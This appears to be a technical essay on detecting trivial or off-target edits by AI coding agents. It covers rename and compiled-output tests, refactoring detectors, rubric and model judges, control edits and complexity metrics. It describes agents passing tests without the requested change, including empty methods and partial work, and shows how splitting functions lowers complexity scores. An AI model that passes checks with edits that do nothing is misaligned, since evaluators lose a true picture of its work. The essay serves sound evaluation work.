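Control edits show what a scorer would reward, but to find out how many of a system's own edits are trivial, the evaluator has to classify them. Doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate that a person takes 15 minutes to decide whether one small change affects a program's behaviour. They also cite a 1980 experiment in which testers got about 80% of such decisions right.

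A script can do most of the sorting with six tests. It runs them in order of increasing compute, stops at the first one on which the original and edited programs match, and records that test.

| Test | What it newly recognises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | The null edit | The two files |
| Same text without whitespace and comments | Reformatting, changed comments | A tokeniser, which splits code into words and symbols |
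| Same syntax tree | Redundant brackets, a different style of quotation mark | A parser |
| Same tree after consistent renaming | Renamed local variables | A parser that also tracks where each name is valid |
| Same compiled output | Some rewritten expressions, some code that can never run | A working build |
| Same results on generated inputs | Most other edits that preserve behaviour | Many runs of both versions |

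Comparing two versions of a program after removing whitespace and comments can miss edits that change what the program does. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop, so a script that strips all whitespace could treat moving a line out of a loop as no change. A `#` inside a quoted string doesn't start a comment. Some comments also affect the program. In Go, a comment at the top of a file can determine which operating systems the file is compiled for.

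### Recognising renamed variables

The renaming test has four steps:

1. Parse both versions into syntax trees. This drops comments, redundant brackets and any spacing that has no meaning.
2. Resolve scopes. For each name, find the declaration it refers to and decide whether that declaration is local to one function. Python has no separate declarations for local variables, so the first assignment counts as one.
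3. Go through each function from the top, number its local variables in order of declaration, and replace every use of a variable with its number.
4. Compare the two trees node by node.

Here is a version of the delivery function before an edit:

```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    total = sum(prices)
    fee = 0 if total >= 50 else 4
    if express:
        fee += 5
    return fee
```

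And after it:

```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    amount = sum(prices)  # value of the order
    charge = 0 if (amount >= 50) else 4
    if express:
        charge += 5
    return charge
```

Four of the six lines differ, and a count of changed lines would make this look like a substantial edit. Parsing removes the comment and the extra brackets. The first local variable in each version becomes `v1` and the second becomes `v2`, so both versions turn into this:

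```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    v1 = sum(prices)
    v2 = 0 if v1 >= 50 else 4
    if express:
        v2 += 5
    return v2
```

The trees match, so the edit changed only local names, layout and comments.

Numbering the variables catches inconsistent renames. If the edited function had ended with `return amount`, it would have returned the value of the order instead of the fee. Numbering would have turned that line into `return v1`, which doesn't match `return v2`. A script that replaced every variable with the same placeholder would have missed the bug.

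Scopes matter for a similar reason. Suppose the edit had renamed `total` to `sum`, making the first line `sum = sum(prices)`. This line crashes because Python treats a name as local throughout a function if the function assigns to it anywhere. A script that resolves scopes correctly turns the line into `v1 = v1(prices)` and detects the difference.

The algorithm does not rename the parameters `prices` and `express` because a Python caller can pass them by name, as in `delivery_fee(prices=[20, 10], express=True)`. Renaming either one would break that call. Java callers pass values by position, so a Java version of the script can usually number the parameters too.

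### Comparing compiled output

The next test comes from mutation testing, which measures how good a test suite is. The tester plants small faults in a program, such as a `>` changed to `>=`, and counts how many the tests detect. Each altered program is called a mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them, and the tester wants to discard these before counting.

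Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, tried a simple way to find equivalent mutants. They compiled the original and the mutant with the C compiler gcc and compared the output files byte by byte. If the files were identical, the two programs had to behave identically. They tested the method on 18 C programs in which two of them and another colleague had already identified 990 equivalent mutants by hand. Kintis and colleagues later repeated the test on 196 known equivalent mutants in Java.

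| Language | Compiler or optimiser | Known equivalent mutants | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | gcc without optimisation | 990 | 101 (10%) |
| C | gcc at its second optimisation level | 990 | 301 (30%) |
| Java | javac, the standard compiler | 196 | 0 |
| Java | Soot, a separate optimiser | 196 | 105 (54%) |

The method depends heavily on the optimiser, which rewrites code into a faster form and often turns two ways of writing a calculation into the same instructions. The standard Java compiler does little of this because Java leaves most optimisation until the program runs. Results also varied widely between programs. At gcc's second optimisation level, the method detected all 9 equivalent mutants in one C program but only 9% of those in another.

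Papadakis and colleagues also applied the method to 129,161 mutants of six large C programs, including Git and the text editor Vim. It identified 9,551 of them, or 7.4%, as equivalent to the original. No single optimisation level found them all, and the highest level found 84% of those detected at any level, so it is worth compiling at more than one. The whole process took less than three seconds per mutant, almost all of it spent compiling.

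The 30% rate is weak evidence about renames, because the optimiser has to eliminate a real difference in the calculation to match a mutant with its original. A local variable's name normally doesn't reach the machine code, so comparing compiled C should catch nearly every local rename if the compiler leaves out debug information, which records names and line numbers so that developers can trace a crash back to the source. A rename or an added blank line can change this information.

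Python's compiled files always contain local variable names, so an evaluator working in Python has to rely on the renaming algorithm. Renaming a variable can sometimes change the compiled program in C too. For example, `assert(total > 0)` puts the text `total > 0` into the program for use in an error message, so renaming `total` changes the output.

For optimisation tasks, comparing the compiled machine code can reveal a trivial edit without any timing. If two versions compile to identical machine code, they run the same instructions, so any measured speedup between them is noise.

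When the task is refactoring, matching machine code is much weaker evidence of a trivial edit. In C, replacing the number 50 with a named constant usually leaves the optimised machine code unchanged. Moving a few lines into a small helper function can do the same, because the optimiser may copy the helper's code back into place. Either change could be what the developer asked for.

### Running both versions on generated inputs

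When the compiled outputs differ, the evaluator can still run both programs on many generated inputs and compare the results. A single difference on a valid input proves that the edit changed behaviour. If no difference appears, the strength of the evidence that behaviour is unchanged depends on how well the inputs exercise the edited code.

The delivery function's original bug shows how weak that evidence can be. The faulty and corrected versions differ only when a non-express order totals exactly 50. Suppose a generator picks totals evenly from the whole numbers 1 to 200 and makes half the orders express. One input in 400 would reveal the difference, so 100 inputs would miss it 78% of the time and 1,000 inputs 8% of the time. A generator that found the constant 50 in the code and tried 49, 50 and 51 would reveal the difference almost at once.

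In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six language models to judge whether short programs met their written requirements and to propose a fix for any program they rejected. He then tested a filter that Jin and Chen devised to catch mistaken rejections. The filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the task's tests and on inputs written by a language model. If both behave the same, the fix has corrected nothing, so the filter overturns the rejection.

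On 195 occasions, the reviewers rejected a Python program that was labelled correct. In 39 of these cases, the fix and the original behaved the same on every generated input. These fixes were meant to change behaviour, but there was no sign that they did. They may not all have been small edits, and some might differ from the original on an input that the generator never tried. The filter overturned another 23 rejections because the fix failed where the original didn't.

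*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found the same kind of failure when models planted faults in Java code. It reports that 3.1% of GPT-4o's mutants were equivalent to the original, compared with 2.0% for Major, a tool that plants faults by fixed rules.

An evaluator who treats every difference from the original program's output as damage would also penalise some good repairs. In 82 of Farrag's cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original gave different outputs on some generated input. He checked these inputs against the written requirements, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original in only 2. In most of the others, the requirements did not clearly allow the input. Programs that use random numbers or the current time can also give different results on two runs of the same code.

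A short argument shows why equivalence is undecidable. Suppose some procedure could decide it for every pair of programs. Take any program P and write two more programs. The first returns 0. The second runs P, ignores its result and then returns 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A script can still correctly decide equivalence for many ordinary programs, as long as it can also return "don't know".

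### Naming the kind of change

Evaluators who also want to know what an edit did can use a refactoring detector, which compares two versions of a program and lists the changes by name. The best known is RefactoringMiner, a tool for Java from Concordia University. According to *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024), it recognised 60 types of refactoring at the time.

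RefactoringMiner first matches statements in the old version with statements in the new one. It then infers a refactoring from the differences within each matched pair, using rules like the one for renamed methods that Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues gave their models. If several statements from an old method match statements in a new method that the old one now calls, the likely change is Extract Method, which moves part of a long method into a separate method.

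Xu and colleagues cite a precision of 99% and a recall of 94% for RefactoringMiner, which means that 99% of the refactorings it reports are real and that it finds 94% of all real refactorings.

Both rates depend on the tool's version and on the code. In *RefDiff* (2017), which introduced a competing detector, an early version of RefactoringMiner had a precision of 95.6% but a recall of only 72.8%. The developers of ReExtractor+, another competitor, argue in *An Automated Approach to Discovering Software Refactorings by Comparing Successive Versions* that the precision of existing detectors needs substantial improvement. Developers have an interest in reporting high scores for their own tools and weaknesses in competing ones. Language models may also combine changes in ways that developers seldom do, so an evaluator should check a sample of the detector's output by hand.

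A missed refactoring matters most when the evaluator is looking for trivial edits. If an edit extracts a method and renames a variable, but the detector reports only the rename, the edit wrongly looks trivial. The renaming algorithm can prevent this mistake because the two trees match only if nothing but local names changed.

RefactoringMiner lists the refactorings in an edit, but the same edit may also contain a bug fix or a new feature. PurityChecker, which extends RefactoringMiner, takes the refactorings it found and examines how the original statements changed, to separate pure refactorings from those mixed with other changes. Xu and colleagues, who used PurityChecker to select their benchmark's tasks, cite a precision of 95% and a recall of 88%.

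### Edits that the tests misjudge

Some changes look like harmless renames but alter what a program does, while some padding looks like real work.

| Edit | Does behaviour change? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a public method | Yes, for any outside program that calls it | A script that renumbers every name treats it as harmless |
| Rename a private field that a library writes to a file | Yes, the file's contents change | A script that renumbers private fields treats it as harmless |
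| Rename a method that the program looks up by name | Yes, the lookup fails | The program compiles, and tests that never reach the lookup still pass |
| Swap two assignments that don't affect each other | No | The trees differ, so it looks like a change of structure |
| Add a function that nothing calls | No | The trees differ, and the compiled output often does too |

The second and third rows are the easiest to overlook. Serialisation libraries, which turn data into text or bytes for storage or sending, often use field names as labels. Renaming a field from `total` to `amount` can then stop a program from reading its own old files, even if no other code refers to that field. Reflection lets a running program find its own methods and fields from a piece of text, and a compiler generally can't tell that the text refers to a renamed method. It is safest to renumber only variables declared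 inside functions, though even that can go wrong in Python, where `print(f"{total=}")` prints the variable's name along with its value.

Padding is harder to detect. An optimising C compiler will usually drop an unused function if no other file could call it, so the compiled output may still match the original's. Otherwise, the compiler has to keep the function. The evaluator can instead search the edited version for new functions that nothing calls, although a library may have good reasons to add such a function for its users.

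### A check that a rename would satisfy

Some refactoring tools already check for edits that do nothing. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a system in which several agents plan, write and check a refactoring of a Java file. One check requires the new source text to differ from the old by more than whitespace. If the model returns the file unchanged, the system can prompt it again.

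This check catches the null edit and pure reformatting. But renaming one local variable changes more than whitespace, so it should pass unless the required difference is large. It should also pass REFINE's other checks, which require that the number of code smells (patterns that an analysis tool associates with poor structure) does not increase, that the public interface and at least 85% of the methods survive, and that the file stays within set size limits.

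Waseem and colleagues ran the system on 450 files with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted 1,283 of the 1,350 outputs as successful refactorings, but only 990 outputs reduced the number of detected smells. So at least 293 of the successes didn't reduce it, although every file started with at least one smell. Some of these edits may have improved the code in ways that the analysis tool doesn't measure, or removed one smell and introduced another. This group would be the first place to look for renames, and the renaming test could sort it quickly.

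### What a match means for the task

The tests can show that an edit is small or that it probably left behaviour unchanged. Whether that makes the edit worthless depends on what the developer asked for.

In bug repair, two programs with the same compiled output have the same bug, so a match shows that the edit did not fix it. A mismatch can still come from a very small edit, such as adding the one equals sign that repaired the delivery function. If the task is to remove the duplicated delivery threshold, a match on the renaming test means that the edit has failed, but a good edit should produce identical results on generated inputs.

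Readability is the hardest case. The renaming test discards local names, so an edit that changes only those names matches the original whether the new ones are informative or meaningless. If the request was for clearer comments, even an edit that fully met it would match the original once the script removed the comments.

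## Checking that the requested change was made

A target check should reject both trivial edits and large edits that make some other change, since neither meets the request. It works like a fail-to-pass test, but on the text of the code instead of its behaviour. The unedited code fails the check, so adding one to a refactoring task lowers the null score from 100% to zero.

Evaluators can write a script that examines the code's structure, have someone check the edit against a list of requirements, or ask a person or a model whether the edit did what the developer wanted.

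### Scripts that look for the change

The delivery request was to state the threshold of 50 once instead of twice. A few lines of Python can check that:

```python
import ast

def test_threshold_stated_once():
    tree = ast.parse(open("delivery.py").read())
    fifties = [node for node in ast.walk(tree)
               if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and node.value == 50]
    assert len(fifties) == 1
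```

The script parses the file and passes it only if the number 50 appears exactly once in the code. The unchanged function fails because it has two, as does the version with a renamed variable. The restructured version passes, and so would a version that kept the nested conditions but compared the total with a constant defined at the top of the file. The script would still reject a good edit if the file contained an unrelated 50, such as a weight limit, and accept a bad edit that wrote the second threshold as `49 + 1`.

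*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg et al., 2025) contains 100 tasks built around checks like this. Each task requires changes to several files in one of nine Python projects. For every required change, programmers wrote a test that parses the file and checks for the right general structure rather than exact wording. A task has 6.5 such tests on average, and the agent must pass them all. An agent running GPT-4 completed 22% of the tasks from short instructions, while a human developer with five minutes per task completed 87%. Longer instructions that named the files to edit raised the agent's score only to 27%. For about 44% of the tests that looked for a change, the agent had not touched the target file.

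GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method is still useful, partly because the separate tests show which part of a job the agent skipped. But the tests only parse the code, so an edit could pass all of them and still break the program. Anyone using structural tests should also run the project's ordinary tests.

### What a detector found among passing edits

Writing structural tests by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues avoided this by asking models to perform named refactorings and checking the results with RefactoringMiner, which detects refactorings in Java code. Their 1,099 tasks cover six kinds of refactoring. An edit succeeds only if it compiles, passes the tests and contains the requested refactoring.

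The last column below shows how many passing edits from five of their nine models lacked the requested change. These figures were calculated from the counts they published for each check.

| Model | Compiled and passed tests | Detector found the refactoring | Both | Passed without the refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 554 | 674 | 457 | 97 (17.5%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 537 | 636 | 438 | 99 (18.4%) |
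| GPT-3.5 | 199 | 142 | 82 | 117 (58.8%) |
| CodeLLaMa-7B | 41 | 48 | 12 | 29 (70.7%) |
| CodeLLaMa-13B | 14 | 15 | 1 | 13 (92.9%) |

The compile-and-test criterion overstates the performance of weaker models most. GPT-4o-mini passed it 2.7 times as often as GPT-3.5, but produced working code with the requested refactoring 5.3 times as often. In 115 of their 151 passes, the six small coding models had not made the requested refactoring.

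The last column counts trivial edits together with edits that made a different improvement, edits that made only part of the requested change, and good edits that the detector missed. Xu and colleagues don't break the figures down, so null edits and renames could make up nearly all of the total or almost none of it.

The effect of detector error is easier to estimate. At RefactoringMiner's cited precision of 99% and recall of 94%, GPT-4o-mini's 438 detections would correspond to about 461 edits that contained the refactoring (438 × 0.99 / 0.94). Its share of off-target passes would then fall from 18% to 14%. The same correction would lower DeepSeek-V3's share to 13% and GPT-3.5's to 57%. Recall would have to be about 82% for missed detections alone to explain all 99 of GPT-4o-mini's off-target passes.

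That is possible, because the cited rates come from developers' changes, not models' edits. Xu and colleagues inspected 200 of their tasks by hand, but those were also developers' refactorings. Inspecting the 99 edits would have been more informative.

Some off-target passes did involve meaningless edits, such as the empty methods that the pair of cooperating agents wrote and the detector rejected. In that setup, one agent wrote the refactoring and the other reviewed it. It otherwise did well, raising GPT-4o-mini's successes from 438 to 579. It is a little surprising that the empty methods passed the tests, since Xu and colleagues had excluded every task in which no test ran the refactored code. Perhaps the program kept using the old method and the agent added an empty one beside it.

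The detector can't replace the tests either. It found the requested refactoring in 636 of GPT-4o-mini's edits, and 198 of those failed to compile or broke a test. It also checks only what kind of change was made. An agent asked to extract a method could move one unimportant line into a new method, and the detector would report an extraction.

Similarity to the developers' code is a much worse check. Xu and colleagues also computed CodeBLEU, the similarity score from the Montréal study. CodeLLaMa-13B averaged 0.558 with one successful refactoring, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.547 with 438. A refactoring leaves much of a method unchanged, so a model can score well on similarity without doing the refactoring.

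Even a stronger model often makes off-target edits when the request is harder. Xu and colleagues gave 200 of the tasks to GPT-5.1-Codex, an agent with access to the whole project. It succeeded on 138 of 167 single refactorings (82.6%), but on only 13 of 33 compound ones (39.4%), which combine two changes, such as extracting part of a method and moving it to another class. If each half of a compound task were as easy as a single refactoring, and the halves were independent, about 68% should have succeeded. With only 33 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%, still well below 68%. In most of its failures, the agent did only part of the job or made a different change. If it extracts the code but doesn't move it, the result will often still compile and pass every test.

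### Written requirements

A detector recognises a fixed set of changes, and many requests fall outside that set, such as "put this duplicated logic in one place and remove the old copies". For these, an evaluator can write a rubric, which is a list of statements that a person or model marks as true or false of each edit.

*SWE Atlas* has 70 refactoring tasks, with an average of 18 tests and 17 rubric items each. The items cover four things:

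- whether the agent did the restructuring, such as removing duplication
- whether it cleared away old definitions and unused imports
- whether it did harm, such as breaking an interface
- whether it updated the documentation

The first three items are mandatory. An edit succeeds only if it passes the tests and meets every mandatory item, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5.

Models running in the same simple agent software would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks on tests alone, but they scored between 10% and 39% with the rubric included. The best result overall was 48.6%, by Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

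Much of the difference comes from unfinished work. In a task on the load-testing tool k6, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and remove the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old methods and their variables in place. The edit also failed a test because the new method repeated work instead of reusing an earlier result. Without that mistake, the leftover code would probably not have broken any test, and only the rubric would have revealed it.

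Hong and colleagues use a similar list to decide whether a migration took place. Their 20 tasks have 136 criteria, written as project-specific questions. A model reads the old and new source code, answers each question three times, and must cite evidence for any failure. The majority answer counts, and a run that fails any criterion scores zero. Of the 118 runs that passed every fixed check, 30 had not migrated the code, and the audit identified all of them.

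These all-or-nothing lists magnify small errors by the judge. Suppose a task has 15 mandatory items and the judge wrongly fails each one 1% of the time. About 14% of faultless edits would then fail. Taking the majority of several answers helps. In Hong and colleagues' audit, all three answers agreed in 96.3% of cases, yet 35 of the 340 runs that passed had at least one criterion on which one of the three answers was a fail. The judge's errors are less likely to let a bad edit pass, because an edit that misses three requirements passes only if the judge is wrong about all three.

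### Models that approve too much

Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues tried a much simpler method of judging. They gave a model the original code, the name of the refactoring and the edited code, and told it to answer only 1 for success or 0 for failure. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 judged each other's edits to the textbook examples, and the researchers compared the verdicts with their own.

According to the paper, DeepSeek-V3 approved 94% of edits where people approved 80%, and GPT-4o-mini approved 70% where people approved 50%. Cohen's kappa was 0.047 for DeepSeek-V3, barely above chance, and 0.345 for GPT-4o-mini.

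The raw agreement behind the 0.047 was 77.7%, which sounds respectable. The paper gives no table of verdicts, but these counts, worked out from its percentages, reproduce its agreement figures:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 174 | 41 |
| Model rejected | 10 | 4 |

The model and the people agreed on 178 of 229 edits, nearly all of them edits that people approved. A judge that approved every edit without reading it would have agreed with people on 184 (80.3%), slightly more than the model. A target check is meant to catch the edits that people rejected, and the model caught four of those 45.

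Kappa reveals the problem because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who approve 94% and 80% of edits at random would agree about 76.6% of the time, so kappa is (0.777 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or 0.047. The researchers also report a version of kappa meant to adjust for lopsided samples, and interpret its value of 0.555 as moderate agreement. A judge that approved every edit would have scored 0.61 on that measure.

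The paper probably mixes up the two judges. In its main results, people accepted 184 of DeepSeek-V3's 229 edits (80%) and 133 of GPT-4o-mini's (58%). The sample with 80% human approval therefore appears to be DeepSeek-V3's edits, which GPT-4o-mini judged.

The other pair of approval rates can't be right either. With the published raw agreement of 70.7%, rates of 70% and 50% would give a kappa of 0.41, not 0.345. All the published agreement figures fit if DeepSeek-V3 approved 190 of GPT-4o-mini's edits, or 83%, and people approved 133. DeepSeek-V3 would then have accepted 62 of the 96 edits that people rejected. The conclusion that both models were too lenient still holds after these corrections, but the paper is poor evidence about which was worse.

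### Stronger judges with narrower questions

More recent judges have done much better. Hong and colleagues asked two software engineering researchers to decide whether 156 of the submissions were genuine migrations, without seeing the verdicts of the model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers and the model agreed on 140 (kappa 0.795). The model accepted only 2 of the 67 submissions that the researchers rejected, but it rejected 14 of the 89 that they accepted. Its errors were mostly too strict, the opposite of the pattern in the Montréal study.

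*SWE Atlas* compared three models' grades with human grades on 200 rubric items. Agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, each grade covered a single statement, and the sample also included test-writing tasks and questions about code.

This improvement can't all be credited to better models, because the judging setup changed too. The newer judges answered specific questions, while the older ones gave an overall verdict on a named refactoring. GPT-5.6 Sol was also given both versions of the whole project, had to cite evidence, and answered three times. None of these studies tested the old one-line prompt on a new model, so we don't know how much each change contributed. A 2026 model asked "was this a success?" may not agree with people as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

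A judge may also favour edits by models related to it. Hong and colleagues checked for this because their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the systems under test. It passed 57.1% of submissions from GPT models and 72.5% of the others. These rates give no sign of favouritism, although they could conceal some if the GPT models' edits were in fact worse.

### Control edits for the judge

The simplest protection is to mix edits with known answers into the sample that the judge sees. An evaluator can take null and rename-only edits from the control set used to test the scorer, format them like the real edits, and shuffle them in without labels. A good judge should reject all of them. This needs no human labelling because the evaluator made the controls and knows that none of them does what the task asks.

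A judge that rejects all 30 of 30 control edits could still be accepting up to about 10% of such edits. If it rejects all 60 of 60, the limit falls to about 5%.

Null edits are the easiest control to recognise because the two versions are identical. A judge might reject all of them and still accept half-finished work, so it helps to include some partial edits. An evaluator can make these by taking the developers' own change and undoing one part of it, for example by restoring an old method they removed. The sample should also include some complete changes by developers, to expose a judge that rejects nearly everything.

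With both kinds of control, the evaluator can roughly correct an approval rate. If the judge approves a share *a* of the system's edits, a share *f* of the bad controls and a share *t* of the good ones, the estimated share of good edits is:

(a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge approves 70% of the edits, 20% of the bad controls and 95% of the good ones. The estimate is 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%. Real failures are often harder to spot than the controls, and when they are, the true share is lower. The formula is useless when *f* is close to *t*. The judge in the table above accepted 91% of the edits that people rejected and 95% of those they accepted, so its approval was almost no help in telling good edits from bad ones.

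### Whether a maintainer would merge it

A project's maintainers already judge edits when they decide whether to merge them. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. When the evaluation group METR asked maintainers to review agents' pull requests that had passed a benchmark's tests, the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

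This standard handles trivial edits well. A null edit gives a maintainer nothing to merge, and few maintainers would accept a pointless rename when the request was for restructuring. The standard also allows solutions that nobody anticipated.

A maintainer may refuse a change because it lacks documentation or doesn't follow the project's style, even though it does exactly what was requested. A merge rate therefore reflects many standards besides whether the requested change was made. It is more useful to ask reviewers separately whether the requested change is present and whether they would merge the edit. They should also see some changes that developers did merge, without being told which ones. If reviewers would reject a fifth of those, it is unfair to expect an agent to score 100%.

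### Good edits that miss the target

The main objection to target checks is that they can reject valid solutions, since a problem can often be solved in several ways and a check may be based on only one. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) lists this among its limitations. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, cite an OpenAI audit of tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models had failed to solve. In 35.5% of those tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked things the task had never mentioned. Some of GPT-5.1-Codex's failures on compound refactorings may also have been reasonable alternative solutions.

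How far the objection holds depends on the request. If a developer asks for a particular method to move to a particular class, an edit that improves the code in some other way does not fulfill the request. If the developer asks for a result, such as a threshold that appears only once, the check should look for that result and accept any way of reaching it. Most of the unfair cases come from treating one developer's solution as the only correct one.

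*SWE Atlas* takes two precautions against this. Three experts reviewed each task, and the benchmark dropped any rubric item that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. It also instructs the judge to treat anything listed after "such as" as only an example. If an item mentions moving a helper into a shared package "such as" a named folder, moving it into a different shared folder is also acceptable.

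These precautions seem to work, because the edits that passed were often quite different from the developers' own. The overlap between the two sets of added lines averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Shi and colleagues tried to fix the tests so that they pass if and only if the agent has applied the refactoring correctly. They collected 29,782 commits whose messages mentioned refactoring and that changed both the code and its tests, and kept 170. Experts rewrote the task descriptions and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. The best of six models, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of the tasks. The agents tended to change the central files and miss other places that depended on them. About 90% of the developers' changes touched 20 files or fewer, while about 90% of the changes made by the two agents examined touched about 10 files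 or fewer.

Tests can catch an incomplete refactoring if the unfinished part breaks something. They will usually miss an old copy of the code that still works, so this approach suits moves and interface changes better than removing duplicate code. Shi and colleagues describe running the tests on the developers' finished versions but do not mention running them on the unedited code, so anyone using the benchmark should measure its null score first.

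Whichever check is used, someone should read a sample of the edits that pass the tests but miss the target. Xu and colleagues' study has only 99 such edits for GPT-4o-mini. The renaming test would pick out those that changed only local names, and a reader could sort the rest into partial work, wrong changes and good alternatives. If good alternatives are common, the target is too narrow, and the evaluator can report a second figure that includes them.

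Hong and colleagues did something similar with the 14 submissions that their judge rejected but people accepted. Twelve of them would have failed the behaviour tests anyway, so the judge's strictness kept at most two submissions out of the next stage.

Some requests, such as "Make this code easier to maintain," don't name a change that a script or a rubric could look for, so the evaluator has to find out whether the code became easier to maintain.

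## Measuring whether code became easier to read and maintain

When a developer asks only for more maintainable code, a rename may be a good answer. Fowler's catalogue of refactorings includes Rename Variable, and a descriptive name saves readers from having to work out what a variable such as `d2` holds. An evaluator who dismisses every rename as trivial will therefore reject some real improvements. How much this matters depends on how much names help readers, which researchers have measured in controlled experiments.

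### What a good name is worth

In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues showed 128 students and professional programmers up to twelve short functions. Each function came in three versions that differed only in whether the names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. The researchers removed all comments and hid the functions' own names. Participants read a function, then described from memory what it did, and two of the researchers rated the descriptions from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for single letters. The difference between full words and abbreviations could be due to chance, but descriptions of the single-letter versions were rated significantly lower than those of either other version.

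The benefit depended on the function, and only three of the twelve showed a significant difference when analysed individually. One of the three finds prime numbers, and its full-word version had a variable named `isPrimeNumber`, which nearly states what the function does. With quicksort, a well-known sorting algorithm, single letters did no worse than words, probably because programmers recognised the algorithm from its structure.

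Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt instead measured how quickly 72 professional C# developers found one defect in each of six 15-line functions. Every developer worked with all three kinds of identifier name: words, abbreviations and single letters. The study's abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021). When the defect was a logic error, the median developer found it 21% faster with words than with single letters, and 13% faster than with abbreviations. Both effects are small to medium (Cohen's d of 0.31 and 0.34). When the defect was a missing bracket or semicolon, the names made no detectable difference. That makes sense if names help people understand code, since finding a missing bracket takes little understanding.

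These figures could be too low or too high for ordinary code. Comments at the top of each function explained what the letters and abbreviations stood for, and developers went back to those comments more often when the names weren't words. Without the comments, the effect would probably have been larger. But the researchers assigned the letters in alphabetical order, so the letters gave no hint of meaning, and few programmers choose names that badly. A single letter can convey meaning, according to an abstract included in It Will Never Work in Theory.

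*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, by Schankin, Berger and colleagues, compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones made of several words, which is closer to a change a refactoring tool might propose. The 88 Java developers in the study found logic errors about 14% faster with the descriptive names, but again there was no effect on syntax errors.

None of these experiments compared two names that were about equally good. `total` and `amount` are both ordinary words that describe the value of an order, so the results give no reason to expect a benefit from replacing one with the other. But if the programmer had named that variable `weight`, a reader would think delivery is free for parcels of 50 kilograms or more, and changing the name to `total` would prevent that misreading.

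Changing `total` to `weight` would introduce the same mistake, and the code would still compile and pass both tests. Whenever a rename improves the code, reversing it makes the code worse, but both edits get the same score under the compile-and-test criterion.

A reader can judge a small sample of renames. For each one, the evaluator shows the reader the line that computes the value, with the old and new names in random order, and asks which name describes the value better. The random order matters because a reader who knows which name is new may favour it.

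Measuring the effect on comprehension takes much more work. An experiment like Hofmeister's would need a little over 80 developers for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of using words instead of single letters as identifiers. Most evaluators instead use measures that a tool can compute.

### Lines, calls and complexity

The usual structural measures count lines of code, function calls or paths through the code. Renaming a variable doesn't change these counts, unless a longer name makes a formatter split a line in two. An evaluator who relies on these measures will give no credit for a rename, even a helpful one. The measures can also improve without the code becoming easier to maintain.

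Cyclomatic complexity is the best known of them. Thomas McCabe introduced it in 1976, treating a program as a graph. Each stretch of code that always runs from start to finish is a node, and each possible step from one stretch to another is an edge. The complexity is then:

M = E − N + 2P

Here E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes and P is the number of separate functions. The original delivery function, with its bug fixed, has eight nodes, of which three end in a test, four return a fee and one is a shared exit. It has ten edges, two from each of the three tests and one from each of the four returns to the exit. Its complexity is 10 − 8 + 2, or 4, which equals the three decisions plus one.

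One way to lower the average complexity is to split the function:

```python
def express_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 5
    return 9

def standard_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 4

def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    total = sum(prices)
    if express:
        return express_fee(total)
    return standard_fee(total)
```

Another is to put the four possible fees in a list and calculate which one to return. This works because Python treats `True` as 1 and `False` as 0 in arithmetic:

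```python
def delivery_fee(prices, express):
    return [4, 0, 9, 5][2 * express + (sum(prices) >= 50)]
```

| Version | Lines | Calls | Decisions | Average complexity | Places that state the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the bug fixed | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| One variable renamed | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Split into three functions | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Restructured | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
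| List of fees | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All five versions pass both tests. Splitting the function halves the average complexity per function, a larger drop than in the restructured version, even though the threshold still appears twice. If a program has D decisions and F functions, its average complexity is 1 + D/F, so adding functions brings the average closer to 1, however tangled the logic is. An evaluator can avoid this by counting decisions across the whole program, because splitting functions or adding unused ones doesn't lower that count.

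The list of fees would pass even the target check for the duplicated threshold. It also has the fewest lines and decisions and the lowest complexity of the five, yet most readers would probably find it the hardest to follow.

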